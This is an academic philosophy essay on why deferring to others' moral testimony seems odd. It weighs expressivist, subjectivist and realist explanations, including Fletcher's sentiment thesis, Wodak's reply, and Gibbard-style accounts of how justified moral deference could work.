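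The trade-off becomes sharper as expressivists move closer to realists. *Quasi-Realism for Realists* (Streumer 2025) discusses reductive realism, which identifies normative properties with descriptive ones. Critics often call this view relativist, saying it allows two conflicting normative judgments both to be true. Streumer argues that reductive realists can answer this charge in the same way quasi-realists do, and that the remaining difference between the two views is unimportant. If he is right, it would be surprising if only one of them could explain the unease.

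### Deferring about one's own mind

Subjectivists can accept that moral judgments are true and still explain why deference seems foolish. On simple subjectivism, a moral claim reports the speaker's own attitudes. She usually knows these better than anyone else does, so it is irrational for her to defer to others about them.

This explanation works only if the speaker's own attitudes settle the matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia also lists versions of subjectivism on which to be right is to be approved of by the speaker and her friends, by her society, or by everybody. If "wrong" meant "disapproved of by most people in this country", a pollster would know more about right and wrong than the rest of us, and deferring to one should seem normal.

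Even the simple version has the same difficulty with impure deference as the No-Truth Account. Hyun allows that children and drunk people are worse at introspection than sober adults, but many of them still know better than anyone else what they approve and disapprove of. The subjectivist's reasoning implies that their moral deference is irrational too, so it should seem just as odd.

Hyun's other objection is more distinctive. Suppose you overhear Jake say "It is wrong to eat meat", and you wonder whether what he said is true. To avoid thinking it through, you ask Jill, who says that it is, and you take her word for it. Jill knows no more about the relevant facts than you do, and your judgment is not impaired. Taking her word here seems as odd as asking her directly whether eating meat is wrong. But if simple subjectivism is correct, Jake's remark was about his own attitudes, so you have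 deferred to Jill about what Jake disapproves of. That is not irrational, since Jill may know Jake well.

Hyun assumes, without testing it, that people would feel the same unease here as in the original Vegetarian Case. The assumption is reasonable, because a person who accepts that Jake's remark is true would normally conclude that eating meat is wrong. A subjectivist could object that this inference is a mistake and that the mistake causes the unease. On simple subjectivism it is a mistake, since Jake's disapproval doesn't show that you disapprove. But the subjectivist needs people to grasp at some level that moral remarks report the speaker's attitudes, and if people draw the inference so readily, they evidently don't hear moral remarks that way.

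Expressivists can't use the subjectivist explanation, because they deny that the tourist's question about boxing is about his own mind. Ayer rejected subjectivism partly because a man can admit, without contradicting himself, that he sometimes approves of things that are wrong. Such a man knows what he approves of, but he hasn't thereby settled what is right.

For the same reason, the case of Jake and Jill is no problem for expressivists. If calling Jake's remark true amounts to agreeing that eating meat is wrong, then accepting Jill's answer means coming to disapprove of eating meat because she endorsed the remark. Accepting her answer to a direct question about meat would mean coming to disapprove in the same way, so expressivists should expect the two cases to seem equally odd.

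### What expressivists can still use

Expressivists who give up these explanations can still appeal to their central claim, that a moral judgment is a desire-like state. Perhaps testimony is a poor source of such states, even when it is a good source of beliefs. *Internalism and pessimism*, an article in the *Journal of Moral Philosophy*, develops a related idea from motivational internalism, the thesis that moral beliefs are necessarily accompanied by motivational states. It argues that testimony might transmit knowledge and justification but can't warrant motivational states such as moral emotions. The result is a presumption against moral deference, which other considerations can defeat.

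That argument treats moral judgments as beliefs accompanied by motivation, so realists can use it too. Expressivists can argue more directly that if a moral judgment is itself a desire-like state, and testimony can't warrant such states, then testimony can't warrant the judgment. They could also argue that testimony can't easily *produce* such states, which is a psychological claim and the basis of Fletcher's account from moral sentiments. Neither argument requires moral judgments to be incapable of truth.

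## Whether a moral feeling can be formed on another's say-so

Fletcher thinks the tourist's state of mind is odd if he comes to condemn boxing on Ruth's word alone, even before he acts on it. Fletcher compares this to wishful thinking. Acting on wishful beliefs causes trouble, but just being able to believe something because one wanted it to be true would also be strange. He thinks the popular explanation, that deference leaves people without moral understanding, doesn't account for this oddness.

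The evidence for this claim is informal. Pure, direct moral deference seems to be very rare. If someone reported a moral view held only on another person's word, we would probably regard the view as half-hearted and expect them to drop it. And "It's wrong to watch boxing. Ruth told me" sounds like a joke. Fletcher admits that the remark may sound odd for other reasons. Listeners may doubt that anyone is an expert on right and wrong, or they may have expected to hear what is wrong with boxing. To address the second possibility, he inserts the question "How do you know?" before "Ruth told me", so that the reply gives the speaker's source. But a listener who doubts that there are moral experts will find that reply just as odd.

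### The thesis about moral sentiments

Fletcher's explanation concerns moral sentiments, meaning desire-like states such as anger, blame, guilt and resentment. The strong version of his thesis is that nobody can form these on the basis of pure, direct testimony. He relies on the weaker version, that forming them this way is at least difficult. If moral judgments are moral sentiments, the strong version implies that pure, direct moral deference never happens. People may try to defer, or say that they have, but they don't end up with the judgment. On the weaker version, they may succeed, but only with difficulty. Expressivists who identify moral judgments with plans or accepted norms would need a similar thesis about those states.

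If sentiments can't be true or false, nobody can persuade you to adopt one by telling you that it is true. According to Fletcher, the most an adviser can do is tell you that the sentiment would be desirable to have, or that it is fitting, meaning that its object merits it.

Being told that a feeling is desirable doesn't help you much to feel it. You may be convinced that resenting a stranger would avert a disaster or get you tenure, and badly want to resent him, but you can't do it at will. Tenure is also the wrong kind of reason for resentment, since it has nothing to do with whether the stranger deserves to be resented.

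Fittingness is harder to dismiss, because whether someone deserves resentment is what matters. But Fletcher thinks you can't come to love a person just because you're told you ought to, or become angry at him just because you're told anger is appropriate. He traces this difficulty to the nature of moral sentiments, which are responses to how their objects appear to us. We get angry with a colleague because he didn't do his share of the work, and with what he did because of the burden it put on everyone else. We also take our sentiments to be deserved unless something suggests otherwise. When someone's discriminatory behaviour disgusts us, the behaviour seems to deserve our disgust, and we treat the disgust as evidence that the behaviour is wrong.

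We also have less rational control over sentiments than over beliefs. Anger usually fades when we learn that a man was acting in self-defence, or realise that our own bad mood made us misread a remark. But guilt and resentment often persist after we have stopped thinking them justified. Feelings can also keep us from forming beliefs, as when people can't bring themselves to accept that they ought to give away much more of their income. Fletcher compares this to finding a food disgusting. A critic's assurance that the food is delicious is very unlikely to remove the disgust, even if you agree that the disgust is unwarranted.

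### The cousin and the death penalty

Someone who hears only that his friend's cousin did something immoral can infer that he would feel anger or resentment if he knew what it was. But he doesn't know whether the cousin lied, stole or hit someone, so he has nothing in particular to be angry about. If judging that the cousin did wrong consists in having such a feeling, he can't yet make that judgment.

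This conclusion seems too strong. If someone later asked the listener whether the cousin had done anything wrong, he would probably say yes and mean it. Bare reports can also provoke strong feelings. A man who hears from a trusted friend that a colleague did something terrible to his sister may well be furious before he learns what it was. Fletcher allows that listeners can form a sentiment if they enrich what they heard, so he could reply that the man is imagining the details. That reply protects the thesis but suggests that, in practice, people often have enough information to form the sentiment.

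The death penalty case is different because the woman who defers knows as much about capital punishment as her adviser does. Her difficulty is that her existing feelings seem warranted to her. The adviser has told her nothing new about executions and has given her no reason to distrust those feelings, such as evidence that somebody had been manipulating them. It is hard to imagine her coming to blame the people who carry out executions just because he says they act wrongly. Even if she did, her old feelings might persist and make the new judgment hard to sustain.

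This is convincing if she has long been comfortable with the death penalty, but less so if she is undecided, as Fletcher's description of the case also allows. An undecided person may already feel some anger at executions and some at murderers who escape execution, and a friend's verdict might decide between these feelings without having to overcome a settled one. But deference by undecided people also needs explaining. The person in Hyun's Vegetarian Case has no settled view about eating meat, and taking someone else's word for it still seems odd.

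### Where deference causes no trouble

If deference seemed odd in every subject that involves standards of correctness, the oddity would have nothing special to do with feelings. Fletcher offers two apparent exceptions. Many philosophers think that claims about meaning and knowledge are normative, in that they concern how one ought to use a word or what one is entitled to believe. Yet someone can say "'Soñoliento' means sleepy. Ruth told me" or "Hilary knows a lot about economics. Ruth told me" without sounding strange.

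Other philosophers deny this, so Fletcher allows for both possibilities. If these claims are not normative, then perhaps deference seems odd in all normative subjects, and his thesis explains why. If they are normative, it explains why deference is odd in some normative subjects but not others. Judging that something is wrong is closely connected with a feeling, whereas judging that a word means "sleepy" is not closely connected with any.

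Fletcher also expects deference to seem odd about what is loveable, sexy, revolting or shameful, and about beauty, where Kant had already given a similar explanation. When people defer to doctors, it is usually about how to become healthier. It would be stranger to accept on a doctor's word that you would be better off giving up athletic achievement for a little more health. Fletcher suggests that judging one life to be better for you than another is closely tied to what you care about, and that it is hard to start caring about something because somebody told you to.

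He counts this breadth in favour of his account, but other accounts can match it. In *Against Moral Deference*, Covaci (2019) argues that repeated deference is bad because it replaces practical deliberation, and so keeps people from exercising and developing their capacity for it. She applies this argument to moral deference, aesthetic deference and advice about one's own good, without relying on the claim that feelings are hard to acquire.

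Etiquette, where deference seems fine, is an awkward case for Fletcher. He doesn't class it as normative, but his account depends on how closely a judgment is connected with feeling, and judging something rude is closely connected with taking offence. He could say that people ask about etiquette to avoid offending others and needn't feel offended themselves, but people also ask about right and wrong to avoid wronging others.

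### Hard to form, or unreasonable to form

Saying that people can't form a feeling on someone's word could be a psychological claim that the feeling rarely or never comes. It could also mean that the feeling would be unreasonable if it did come, because the other person's word isn't a good reason for it. The first claim can be true when the second is false, as with a nervous flyer who has seen the accident statistics and has excellent reason to be calm, but is still afraid.

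Fletcher mostly writes about the difficulty of forming these feelings from such reports, but in a note he says he doesn't deny that the reports sometimes cause them. He claims that people can't *rationally* form them on those grounds alone. That could mean that feelings don't respond to such reports the way beliefs respond to evidence, or that the reports don't justify the feelings.

Wodak (2021), in *Approving on the Basis of Moral and Aesthetic Testimony*, argues that testimony can justify moral feelings such as disapproval. Suppose Wei, whom you know to be highly reliable, tells you that he saw someone do something wrong, without saying what, and you disapprove of it. Wodak compares this with a case in which Xiao, who is equally reliable, tells you only that he saw someone do something, and you disapprove of that. You have less reason to disapprove in Xiao's case. The only difference is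 the word "wrong", so Wei's use of it must have given you some reason to disapprove.

Wodak thinks that philosophers are mistaken to compare people who defer with people who have seen the thing for themselves. Seeing for oneself may be a better basis for disapproval, but it doesn't follow that testimony is no basis at all. The mistake is like testing whether burnt toast causes cancer by comparing people who eat it with people who smoke, when the two groups should be alike except for the toast.

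The informant's reliability matters too. If Ying, who is only fairly reliable, gives the same report as Wei, you have less reason to disapprove. If Zhao is extremely reliable and describes what he saw as evil and monstrous, you have much more reason. Wodak argues that the reason can be strong enough in such a case to make disapproval reasonable. People who witness wrongdoing don't usually study it for an hour before they disapprove, and we don't consider their disapproval unjustified.

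Someone could object that the same method would justify laughing at a joke one hasn't heard. Suppose Banzai laughs because he hears that Scar said something funny, and Ed laughs because he hears that Scar said something. Banzai's laughter doesn't seem reasonable. Wodak agrees, but denies that the method implies otherwise. The method supports a response only if one person seems to have more reason for it than the other, and Banzai doesn't seem to have any more reason to laugh than Ed.

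That reply is fair, but it leaves open whether moral sentiments are more like amusement or more like the attitude in Wei's case. Wodak chose "thin" attitudes, approval and disapproval, over richer ones such as blame. He also thinks people can form the richer ones on testimony, and suspects that those who deny this confuse what they would do with what they could do. We blame nameless executives for their companies' policies, so he sees no reason why we couldn't blame a known person for an unknown act. But we know what the policies are, and on Fletcher's account that knowledge gives the blame something to respond to. An expressivist could try to keep the thesis for anger and guilt and give it up for disapproval, but disapproval is the attitude that Ayer and many later writers took moral judgments to express.

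The word "wrong" in Wei's report may also convey more than Wodak intends. Wodak stipulates that your disapproval doesn't rest on any guess about what happened. But anyone who hears that a sensible person saw something wrong will suppose that somebody got hurt, cheated or humiliated, and it is hard to ignore that when deciding how much reason you have to disapprove. "Monstrous" suggests even more. The death penalty case would be a cleaner test, because the woman already knows the facts. If a reliable friend tells her that executions are wrong, she probably has more reason to disapprove of them than if he had merely mentioned that they take place, since she has learned that someone with good judgment condemns them. But it is much less obvious that this is enough to justify disapproval when her own careful thinking has left her unmoved.

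Wodak considers another way to explain away his intuitions. Perhaps disapproving on Xiao's word merely fits less well with our other attitudes than disapproving on Wei's, because most of us disapprove only when we have some evidence of wrongdoing. He replies by imagining a person who irrationally believes that every action is wrong. Disapproval would fit that person's other attitudes equally well in both cases, but the person would still seem to have less reason for it in Xiao's. So the intuition seems to depend on how much reason the person has to disapprove, not on how well the attitudes fit together.

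If Wodak is right, Fletcher's explanation is incomplete. On that explanation, believing a moral claim on good testimony is odd because forming the feeling that goes with it is odd. But if testimony is a good reason for the feeling as well, we need to know why responding to that reason seems odd. The difficulty of doing so isn't enough to explain this. If the nervous flyer managed to calm down by reading the statistics, we would be pleased for him, not suspicious. Difficulty explains why we might doubt that the tourist has really come to condemn boxing, but not why there would be anything wrong with it if he had.

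Lewis (2025) argues in *Moral deference and morally worthy attitudes* that feelings and similar attitudes can have moral worth in the same sense that actions can, and that this requires a special sensitivity to whether one's moral reasons for the attitude are sufficient. A person who takes a moral claim fully on trust is strongly disposed not to guard against believing it falsely or without enough justification, so she is also disposed not to try to acquire that sensitivity. Her indignation about the death penalty might then be fitting but have less moral worth than if she had reached it by attending to the reasons. This would explain why successful deference can seem second-rate. But it doesn't require the moral judgment itself to be a feeling, so it gives non-cognitivists no advantage.

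### Drunk people and children

Hyun objects that nothing in Fletcher's argument about desirability and fittingness depends on the person being sober or grown up. A drunk man can't make himself feel guilty just because guilt would be useful. And if a sober adult can't feel guilty merely on hearing that guilt is fitting, the drunk man presumably can't on the driver's word either. So if moral judgments are sentiments, it should be just as hard for him to take the driver's word that he ought to apologise, and his deference should seem just as odd as the vegetarian's. But neither his deference nor four-year-old Cynthia's deference to her father seems as odd.

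Hyun argues that anyone who accepts Fletcher's thesis on these grounds should also accept the parallel one about drunk people and children, unless the original has further support. He doesn't claim that drunk people and children really have this difficulty.

Fletcher's account of sentiments gives some reason to treat the drunk man differently from the woman who defers about the death penalty. The man knows what joke he told and can see that his friend is hurt, so he has something to feel guilty about. He also knows that he is drunk, which gives him reason to distrust his impression that the joke was harmless, and feelings can change when people learn that they have a suspect origin. The woman has no such reason to distrust her own feelings. Still, the man can distrust his complacency without feeling guilty, and he may feel nothing until the morning. Hardly anyone would conclude that, until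 then, he doesn't really think he should apologise.

Cynthia's case is harder, since she has no similar grounds for distrusting her feelings. A defender of the thesis could say that it doesn't hold for small children. A father's scolding may well make a four-year-old feel guilty on the spot, while a friend's remark about boxing won't affect an adult that way. If so, her deference isn't difficult, and that is why it doesn't seem odd.

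This reply is plausible if the thesis is about which feelings people find psychologically hard to form. It fails if the thesis is about which feelings they can form rationally, because a scolding justifies a child's feeling no better than an adult's. One could add that we don't expect children to form their feelings rationally. But then the unease would depend on a standard we apply to adults, and we would need to know why adults should not let a trustworthy friend's verdict guide their feelings. The psychological version is therefore easier to defend against Hyun's objection, but it is also the version that leaves Wodak's question about successful deference unanswered.

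### Realists who can use the same thesis

Fletcher thinks that non-cognitivists aren't the only ones who can use his explanation. Hybrid theorists hold that a moral judgment consists of a belief and a sentiment. They can say that the tourist can easily get the belief from Ruth's word but not the sentiment, so he has only part of a moral judgment. Cognitivists who accept motivational internalism can say something similar.

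Even some moral realists can adopt it. Suppose that to judge an action wrong is to believe that it is fitting to resent the person who did it. If such beliefs can be true whatever anyone feels, the view is a form of realism, which Fletcher calls realist-sentimentalism. On this view, the tourist can form the belief as soon as Ruth speaks, but he can't easily acquire the resentment he now believes is fitting. Similarly, someone who hears only that Colin is admirable may believe or even know it, but won't feel admiration, because he has no idea what Colin has done to deserve it.

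The woman who defers about the death penalty is in a more uncomfortable position. Before the conversation, her feelings matched her beliefs. Now she believes it is fitting to blame the people who carry out executions, but she doesn't blame them. Fletcher describes this mismatch as at least discord and perhaps a kind of irrationality. Any irrationality lies in the combination of attitudes, so it doesn't follow that she was unreasonable to believe her adviser, or that she would be unreasonable to feel the blame if she could.

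David Enoch gives a similar explanation in *Moral Deference*, although he thinks that morality sometimes requires deferring. He suggests that the emotions we associate with moral judgment are usually responses to the particular things that make an action wrong, such as the suffering that a war causes, rather than to the bare fact that it is wrong. As Wodak explains the view, a person who learns only that a war is wrong can either believe it without emotion, which seems cold, or be outraged by its wrongness as such, which is unusual enough to seem odd.

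Fileva (2022), in *Moral Testimony and Collective Moral Governance*, objects that people often make moral judgments without the appropriate emotion, and nobody minds. Someone may judge on good moral grounds that a calamity in a distant country is very bad, yet not feel distraught. Others accept Peter Singer's arguments about what we owe to strangers, but their feelings don't change to match. Fileva concludes that the trouble with deference is relying on other people's emotion or understanding in place of one's own, rather than lacking the emotion.

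Fletcher mentions a similar case, in which a person convinces himself that eating meat is wrong but can't blame people who do it. He counts this as the same problem arising without testimony. But if it were the same problem, the convert to vegetarianism should seem as odd as someone who defers, and he doesn't. We are used to feelings that lag behind arguments. Perhaps we expect them to catch up, because an argument draws attention to something they can respond to, such as the suffering of animals. That would help explain our reaction to the case of the friend's cousin, about whom the listener knows nothing. It explains less in the death penalty case, since the woman already knows all the facts and they don't move her. Her state of mind may be just like the convert's. If so, we must react differently to her because of how she came by her belief.

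On the simplest non-cognitivist view, a tourist who defers to Ruth about boxing but has acquired no feeling about it doesn't yet think it is wrong, whereas on the realist-sentimentalist view he does think so, but his feelings don't match his belief. "Ruth told me" sounds like a joke, which fits the non-cognitivist view fairly well, because listeners seem to doubt that the speaker holds the moral view at all. But we would also understand the tourist if he said, "I believe Ruth that it's wrong, though I can't feel bad about it", and he has acted on that belief by giving up an evening's entertainment.

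How far the thesis supports non-cognitivism over realism depends on how many theories on each side can use it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the unease has a probability of 0.6 on theories that connect moral judgment closely with feeling and 0.2 on all others. Suppose also that such theories account for half of the probability we give to non-cognitivism and a quarter of what we give to realism. Then:

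P(unease | non-cognitivism) = 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4

P(unease | realism) = 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.3

The likelihood ratio is 4/3 in favour of non-cognitivism. For someone who initially thought realism twice as probable as non-cognitivism, the odds on non-cognitivism would rise from 1:2 to 2:3, or from about 33% to 40% if these are the only options. The evidence favours sentimentalist theories over their rivals within each camp more strongly than it favours non-cognitivism over realism. Fletcher expects the most trouble for realists who see no connection between moral judgments and moral sentiments.

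A quarter may be too low a share for realism. Fletcher lists Enoch among the realists who reject realist-sentimentalism, yet Enoch gives much the same explanation of the unease. He only needs to assume that moral judgments and certain emotions normally go together, which a realist can accept without holding that moral beliefs are about emotions. If views that can use this connection account for half of realism's probability, the ratio falls to 1.

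## How expressivists can make sense of justified moral deference

Sometimes a person seems to have good reason to take someone else's word on a moral question. In *Second-Hand Moral Knowledge*, Jones (1999) describes Peter, who has lived for two years in a cooperative house that admits new members only by unanimous decision. The women in the house have rejected several men as sexist. Peter is committed to opposing sexism, but he isn't good at recognising it. Sometimes the others can get him to see what was sexist about a man's behaviour, but often he can't grasp their reasons. He thinks it would be irresponsible simply to trust them, comes to regard the vetoes as unjust, and decides to leave. Jones thinks he should have taken the women's word.

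In a review of Jones's article, Wiland (1999) doubts that Peter needs moral testimony. Peter already presumes that treating people differently because of their sex is wrong unless something special justifies it. If the women tell him that a candidate treats women differently, he can conclude for himself, at least tentatively, that the man is sexist. Expressivists might welcome this, because Peter would then supply the moral attitude and the women only a fact. However, Peter often remains puzzled when the others call someone sexist. He may well have missed a fact in some of these cases, such as who interrupted whom, but probably not in all of them.

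Peter's deference wouldn't be perfectly pure, because he knows that his judgment in this area is poor, but the case is no easier for expressivists. If Jones is right, Peter should still end up with a moral attitude that he didn't work out for himself. The case isn't far-fetched either. Some philosophers think that people in marginalised positions are better placed to judge their own experiences, and that others should therefore defer to them about the moral side of those experiences. Chamberlain (2024), in *Moral testimony and epistemic privilege*, argues that philosophers should defer in this way even in their work, where they might think that their job requires a more critical stance.

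To make sense of Peter's case, an expressivist has to explain what mental state Peter could adopt from the women, how his present attitude could be mistaken, and how the women could be less likely than he is to make such mistakes.

### Plans and accepted norms

On Gibbard's later theory, to judge that something is the thing to do in a situation is to plan to do it if one is in that situation. People often adopt plans on trust. Suppose a walker comes to a fork in thick fog, and her guide, without saying why, tells her to go left. She decides to go left, and now has a plan that works like any other. She can build on it by arranging to phone home from the hut at five, and she will stick to it if the guide falls behind. She doesn't need to feel anything about the left-hand path to have this plan.

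The tourist could treat Ruth's verdict on boxing in the same way. Before she speaks, he has no settled policy about boxing matches. Afterwards he plans to stay away from them, even when the ticket is free and all his friends are going. On Gibbard's earlier theory, he comes to accept norms that call for guilt about watching boxing. He can accept these norms without feeling any guilt, so the difficulty of forming a moral sentiment on someone's word need not stop him from deferring to Ruth.

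Gibbard also represented such states in a way that shows how close moral deference can be to factual deference. He paired each complete description of the facts with a complete system of norms. A moral claim holds or fails relative to each pair, and a person's overall view consists of the pairs she hasn't ruled out. Suppose a candidate for Peter's house keeps interrupting people without noticing. It may be unclear whether he interrupts only women and whether doing so unknowingly is sexist.

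| | Norm A: interrupting only women is sexist even if unintended | Norm B: it is sexist only if intended |
|---|---|---|
| He interrupts only women | Sexist | Not sexist |
| He interrupts everybody | Not sexist | Not sexist |

If Peter accepts norm A but missed the interview, the women's verdict leaves him with only the top left-hand cell, and he learns a fact. If he was at the interview and knows that the man interrupted only women, but can't decide between the norms, the same verdict leaves him with the same cell, and he comes to accept a norm. The first case is impure deference and the second is much closer to pure deference, but in both he rules out a possibility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that, for norm-expressivists, a moral sentence may express both acceptance of norms and a judgment that the action conforms to them, so Peter could defer to the women on either part.

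The obvious objection is that the walker trusts the guide because she wants to reach the hut and he knows which path goes there. If she had no destination, his directions would give her no reason to follow them. Peter has something like a destination, since he wants to oppose sexism and lacks only the ability to recognize it well. But the woman who defers about the death penalty already knows the facts, and it isn't clear what further aim her adviser is helping her to achieve. She could say that she aims not to do wrong. But that aim gives her a reason to defer only if it makes sense for her to think that she is wrong now and that her adviser is more likely to be right. The comparison with the guide therefore shows that people can adopt someone else's moral judgment if it is a plan, but not that they have a reason to.

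Wiland's own version of the story, in which Peter has moved to a house that decides by majority vote, raises another difficulty. Peter likes a candidate but votes no because a housemate he trusts thinks the man seemed a bit sexist and that it would be wisest to pass him over. Wiland calls this accepting advice, which, unlike accepting testimony, necessarily affects what one is motivated to do. In the original story, Peter could have agreed that the rejected men were sexist and still moved out, because he preferred to live in a house where the majority decides. Jones accepts the distinction and replies that the original case involves testimony.

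If moral judgments are plans, even those formed on testimony have to affect motivation. This can be consistent with Wiland's observation, because a plan about one matter can leave others open. Peter could plan to oppose admitting such men on the women's word, and still prefer to live somewhere with a different voting rule.

### How one's own attitude can be mistaken

Gibbard thought that expressivists could vindicate realism about moral discourse, and Schroeter and Schroeder argue that his theory does not. Making sense of deference requires less than vindicating realism. Peter has to be able to think that he may be wrong about a candidate, and a quasi-realist can try to explain that thought without showing that everything realists say is correct.

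A common explanation, from Blackburn, appeals to improvement. People can become more consistent, imaginative, mature or sensitive to detail, and their moral attitudes may change as they do. In *Expressivism and Moral Epistemology*, Valencia Pacheco (2023) calls a moral judgment stable if it would survive all such improvements, and uses stability as a stand-in for truth. On this view, when Peter wonders whether he is wrong about a candidate, he is wondering whether he would still find the man acceptable if he noticed more about how women are treated. His question is still a moral one, not one about his own psychology, because what counts as an improvement is itself a moral question. For example, a drug that made him more tolerant of everyone would change his attitudes without improving them.

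Andy Egan objected in 2007 that this account leaves people unable to suspect themselves of one kind of error. I can think that another person's judgment would survive every improvement open to him and still be wrong, because I may disagree with the view he would still hold. But if being mistaken means holding a view that improvement would remove, I can't think that a judgment of my own would survive every improvement and still be wrong. It seems smug to suppose that everyone except me could be wrong in this way.

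Whatever this shows about quasi-realism in general, it does little to weaken the explanation of deference. The woman who is considering the death penalty doesn't know whether her view would survive further improvement, so she can suspect that it wouldn't and that her adviser already holds the view she would end up with. Only someone who knew that her own view couldn't be improved would be unable to suspect this, and she wouldn't need an adviser.

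### How another judge can be more reliable

Peter also needs to be able to think the women are better judges than he is. According to Gibbard, someone who says the women *know* which men are sexist expresses a plan to rely on the women's judgment. According to Blackburn, calling a judgment knowledge means taking it to be beyond any plausible revision. These proposals explain what Peter would be doing if he credited the women with knowledge, but they don't give him a reason to do it, since he is still trying to decide whether to rely on the women.

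Valencia Pacheco objects instead that even if talk of knowledge expresses a plan, it doesn't follow that a desire-like state can be knowledge. Nobody would call a craving for chocolate well supported by the evidence. An expressivist has to explain why moral judgments differ from cravings in this respect, and what makes one person's moral judgments more reliable than another's.

Golub, in *Expressivism and the Reliability Challenge*, tries to explain why people's moral judgments are largely true, as quasi-realists think they are. He thinks this needs explaining even if minimalism about truth is correct. Minimalists give the same account of truth for every subject, including temperature. Yet it makes sense to ask why people are mostly right about how hot things are, and a good answer is that natural selection favoured organisms that could detect heat. Quasi-realists therefore need an answer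 about morality too. Golub's answer is that people tend to judge correctly when they pay attention to the relevant facts, deliberate carefully, are free of harmful biases and have had the right kind of upbringing.

Golub's answer is about the reliability of moral judgment in general, but it also explains how some people can be more reliable than others, since people differ in all these respects. The women in Peter's house may have had long practice in noticing how men treat them, and Peter may be too ready to excuse men who remind him of himself. Peter also has evidence that the women are reliable, because every time they have brought him to see that something was sexist, he has judged for himself that they were right before he was.

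One could object that Golub leaves out the most important step, which is to explain why careful and unbiased people get closer to the moral truth. The explanation for temperature, by comparison, includes an account of how heat affects the senses. Golub agrees that he can't offer a similar account, but thinks that none is needed. On his view, the function of moral concepts is not to detect a special class of facts, so there is no detecting mechanism to describe. He contrasts this with astrological thinking, which plausibly does have the function of detecting facts. An astrologer who said only that calm and attentive people make the best predictions would not have answered our doubts, because we would still want to know how the planets could influence what astrologers believe.

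This is a reasonable reply to the demand for a mechanism. It helps less when people disagree about which traits make someone a good judge. A man who thinks the women are oversensitive could say, in Golub's terms, that *they* are biased and his own upbringing was the right kind. He and Peter would then defer to different people, and Golub's account gives them no neutral way to settle who is right, though realists don't have one either.

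Valencia Pacheco thinks Golub has shown only that certain methods have gone together with true judgments in the past. A reliable method must also be connected to the truth by more than accident. If I decide by tossing a coin that it is raining, I am not a reliable judge of the weather, even if I happen to be right. He suggests that good methods of moral thinking are means of improving our judgments. Removing a bias makes a person's judgments less arbitrary and more sensitive to detail, and so brings them closer to stability. The truth of the judgment helps explain the method the way a purpose explains an action, as when someone says he took a bottle to refill it.

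His main example is argument. The psychologists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber found that people who often fail reasoning problems alone do much better when they discuss the problems in a group, and concluded that human reasoning evolved for use in argument. They think this holds for moral reasoning too. If the women reached their verdict by arguing it out, Peter has some reason to prefer it to the one he reached alone. He benefits from a discussion he took no part in, as people do when they rely on a jury.

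Valencia Pacheco's proposal adds less to Golub's than it may seem to. A purpose explains why people use a method, but not why the method works. Doctors bled their patients in order to cure them, but it was an accident if anyone got better. So we also have to assume that getting rid of bias or arguing with others improves moral judgments, which is the kind of moral assumption Golub makes openly. Peter can make it too, because he doesn't need to justify his trust in the women to someone with no moral views.

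These accounts also suggest how testimony can be moral evidence without making anything right or wrong. Valencia Pacheco explains moral evidence by how some facts account for others, as when animals' ability to feel pain helps to make it wrong to harm them. What the women say about a candidate doesn't make him sexist, so it can't be evidence of this kind. But as long as the women are reliable, what they say can be evidence in the way that a thermometer reading is evidence of a fever without causing it.

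### Whether moral judgments aim at a minimal kind of truth

A false belief is a mistake, however pleasant or useful it may be. If false moral judgments are mistakes too, it is easy to see why Peter should care who is reliable. Many expressivists think minimalism about truth lets them say so without compromising their expressivism. Valencia-Pacheco (2025) argues in *Expressivists Beware* that they are wrong.

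His target is a proposal that James Brown made in 2022. Brown thinks that a person has a belief if the interpretation that makes best rational sense of her says that she has it. Moral judgments can then be genuine beliefs that happen not to represent anything, and the same norm applies to them as to other beliefs:

A belief that *p* is correct if and only if it is true that *p*.

For a minimalist, the word "true" explains nothing here and only abbreviates an endless list. A belief that Trotsky died in Coyoacán is correct if and only if Trotsky died in Coyoacán, a belief that stealing is wrong is correct if and only if stealing is wrong, and so on. Valencia-Pacheco asks what the items on this list have in common. They seem to involve a single kind of correctness, since we can compare how well justified someone is in holding two beliefs about different things. Minimalists can't say that truth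 unites the items, because they deny that truth explains anything. Expressivists who follow Brown can't say that the items all concern beliefs, because they were relying on the norm to show that moral judgments are beliefs.

Adding that moral judgments can be true or false doesn't help either, because suppositions can also be true or false, and nobody needs evidence to suppose something for the sake of argument.

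Despite the objection, Peter can still think that the women are more reliable than he is. To think that most of what they say about the candidates is true, he only has to think that the men they call sexist usually are sexist. Minimalists think the word "true" is for summing up a long list in this way. But this does not explain why anyone's reliability should bear on a desire-like state, and here I think Valencia-Pacheco is right that minimalism is not enough.

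Expressivists can also appeal to Blackburn's idea of improvement. If people who make moral judgments are trying to reach attitudes that would survive improvement, they have a reason to care about who is closer to having such attitudes. People who crave chocolate have no such aim. This answer relies on a claim about what people aim at when they think about morality, so an expressivist who gives it can no longer say that moral truth is merely a matter of how we use the word "true".

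### Testimony as a reason to be less confident

People can also respond to testimony without adopting anyone's judgment. In *Moral Testimony as Higher-Order Evidence*, Lee, Robson and Sinclair distinguish between using testimony as the basis for a new judgment and using it as a reason to revise confidence in an existing one. Suppose you quickly work out that your share of a restaurant bill is £17.88, but the nine other people at the table, who are as good at arithmetic as you are, all get £17.99. You should be less sure of your answer, because their disagreement suggests you made a mistake. Their testimony is higher-order evidence, meaning evidence about how well you have responded to your other evidence.

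Lee and colleagues argue that the usual objections to moral deference don't apply to this second use of testimony. Even if nobody can form a moral sentiment on another person's word, someone who becomes less sure of a judgment doesn't need to form a new sentiment. Her existing feelings may well weaken along with her confidence, as when we resent a supposed enemy less once we begin to doubt that he wronged us. The objection that people who defer don't understand why their judgment is true doesn't apply either, because a person who suspends judgment has no new judgment to understand. An expressivist who accepts Fletcher's thesis about moral sentiments can therefore allow that testimony should sometimes make us less sure of our moral views.

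This assumes that expressivists can explain what it is to be more or less confident of a moral judgment. Michael Smith has argued that they can't easily do so. A person can be almost certain that something is slightly wrong, or doubtful whether something is terribly wrong, whereas a desire seems to have only one kind of strength. Gibbard's pairs of facts and norms suggest an answer. Peter's confidence that a man is sexist could be the total weight he gives to the pairs on which the man is sexist, and how bad he thinks this would be could depend on the norms in those pairs. It is less clear what it means to give a norm a certain weight, but we would expect the weight to affect how much he hedges. For example, he might vote against the man if another good candidate were available, but be unwilling to denounce him.

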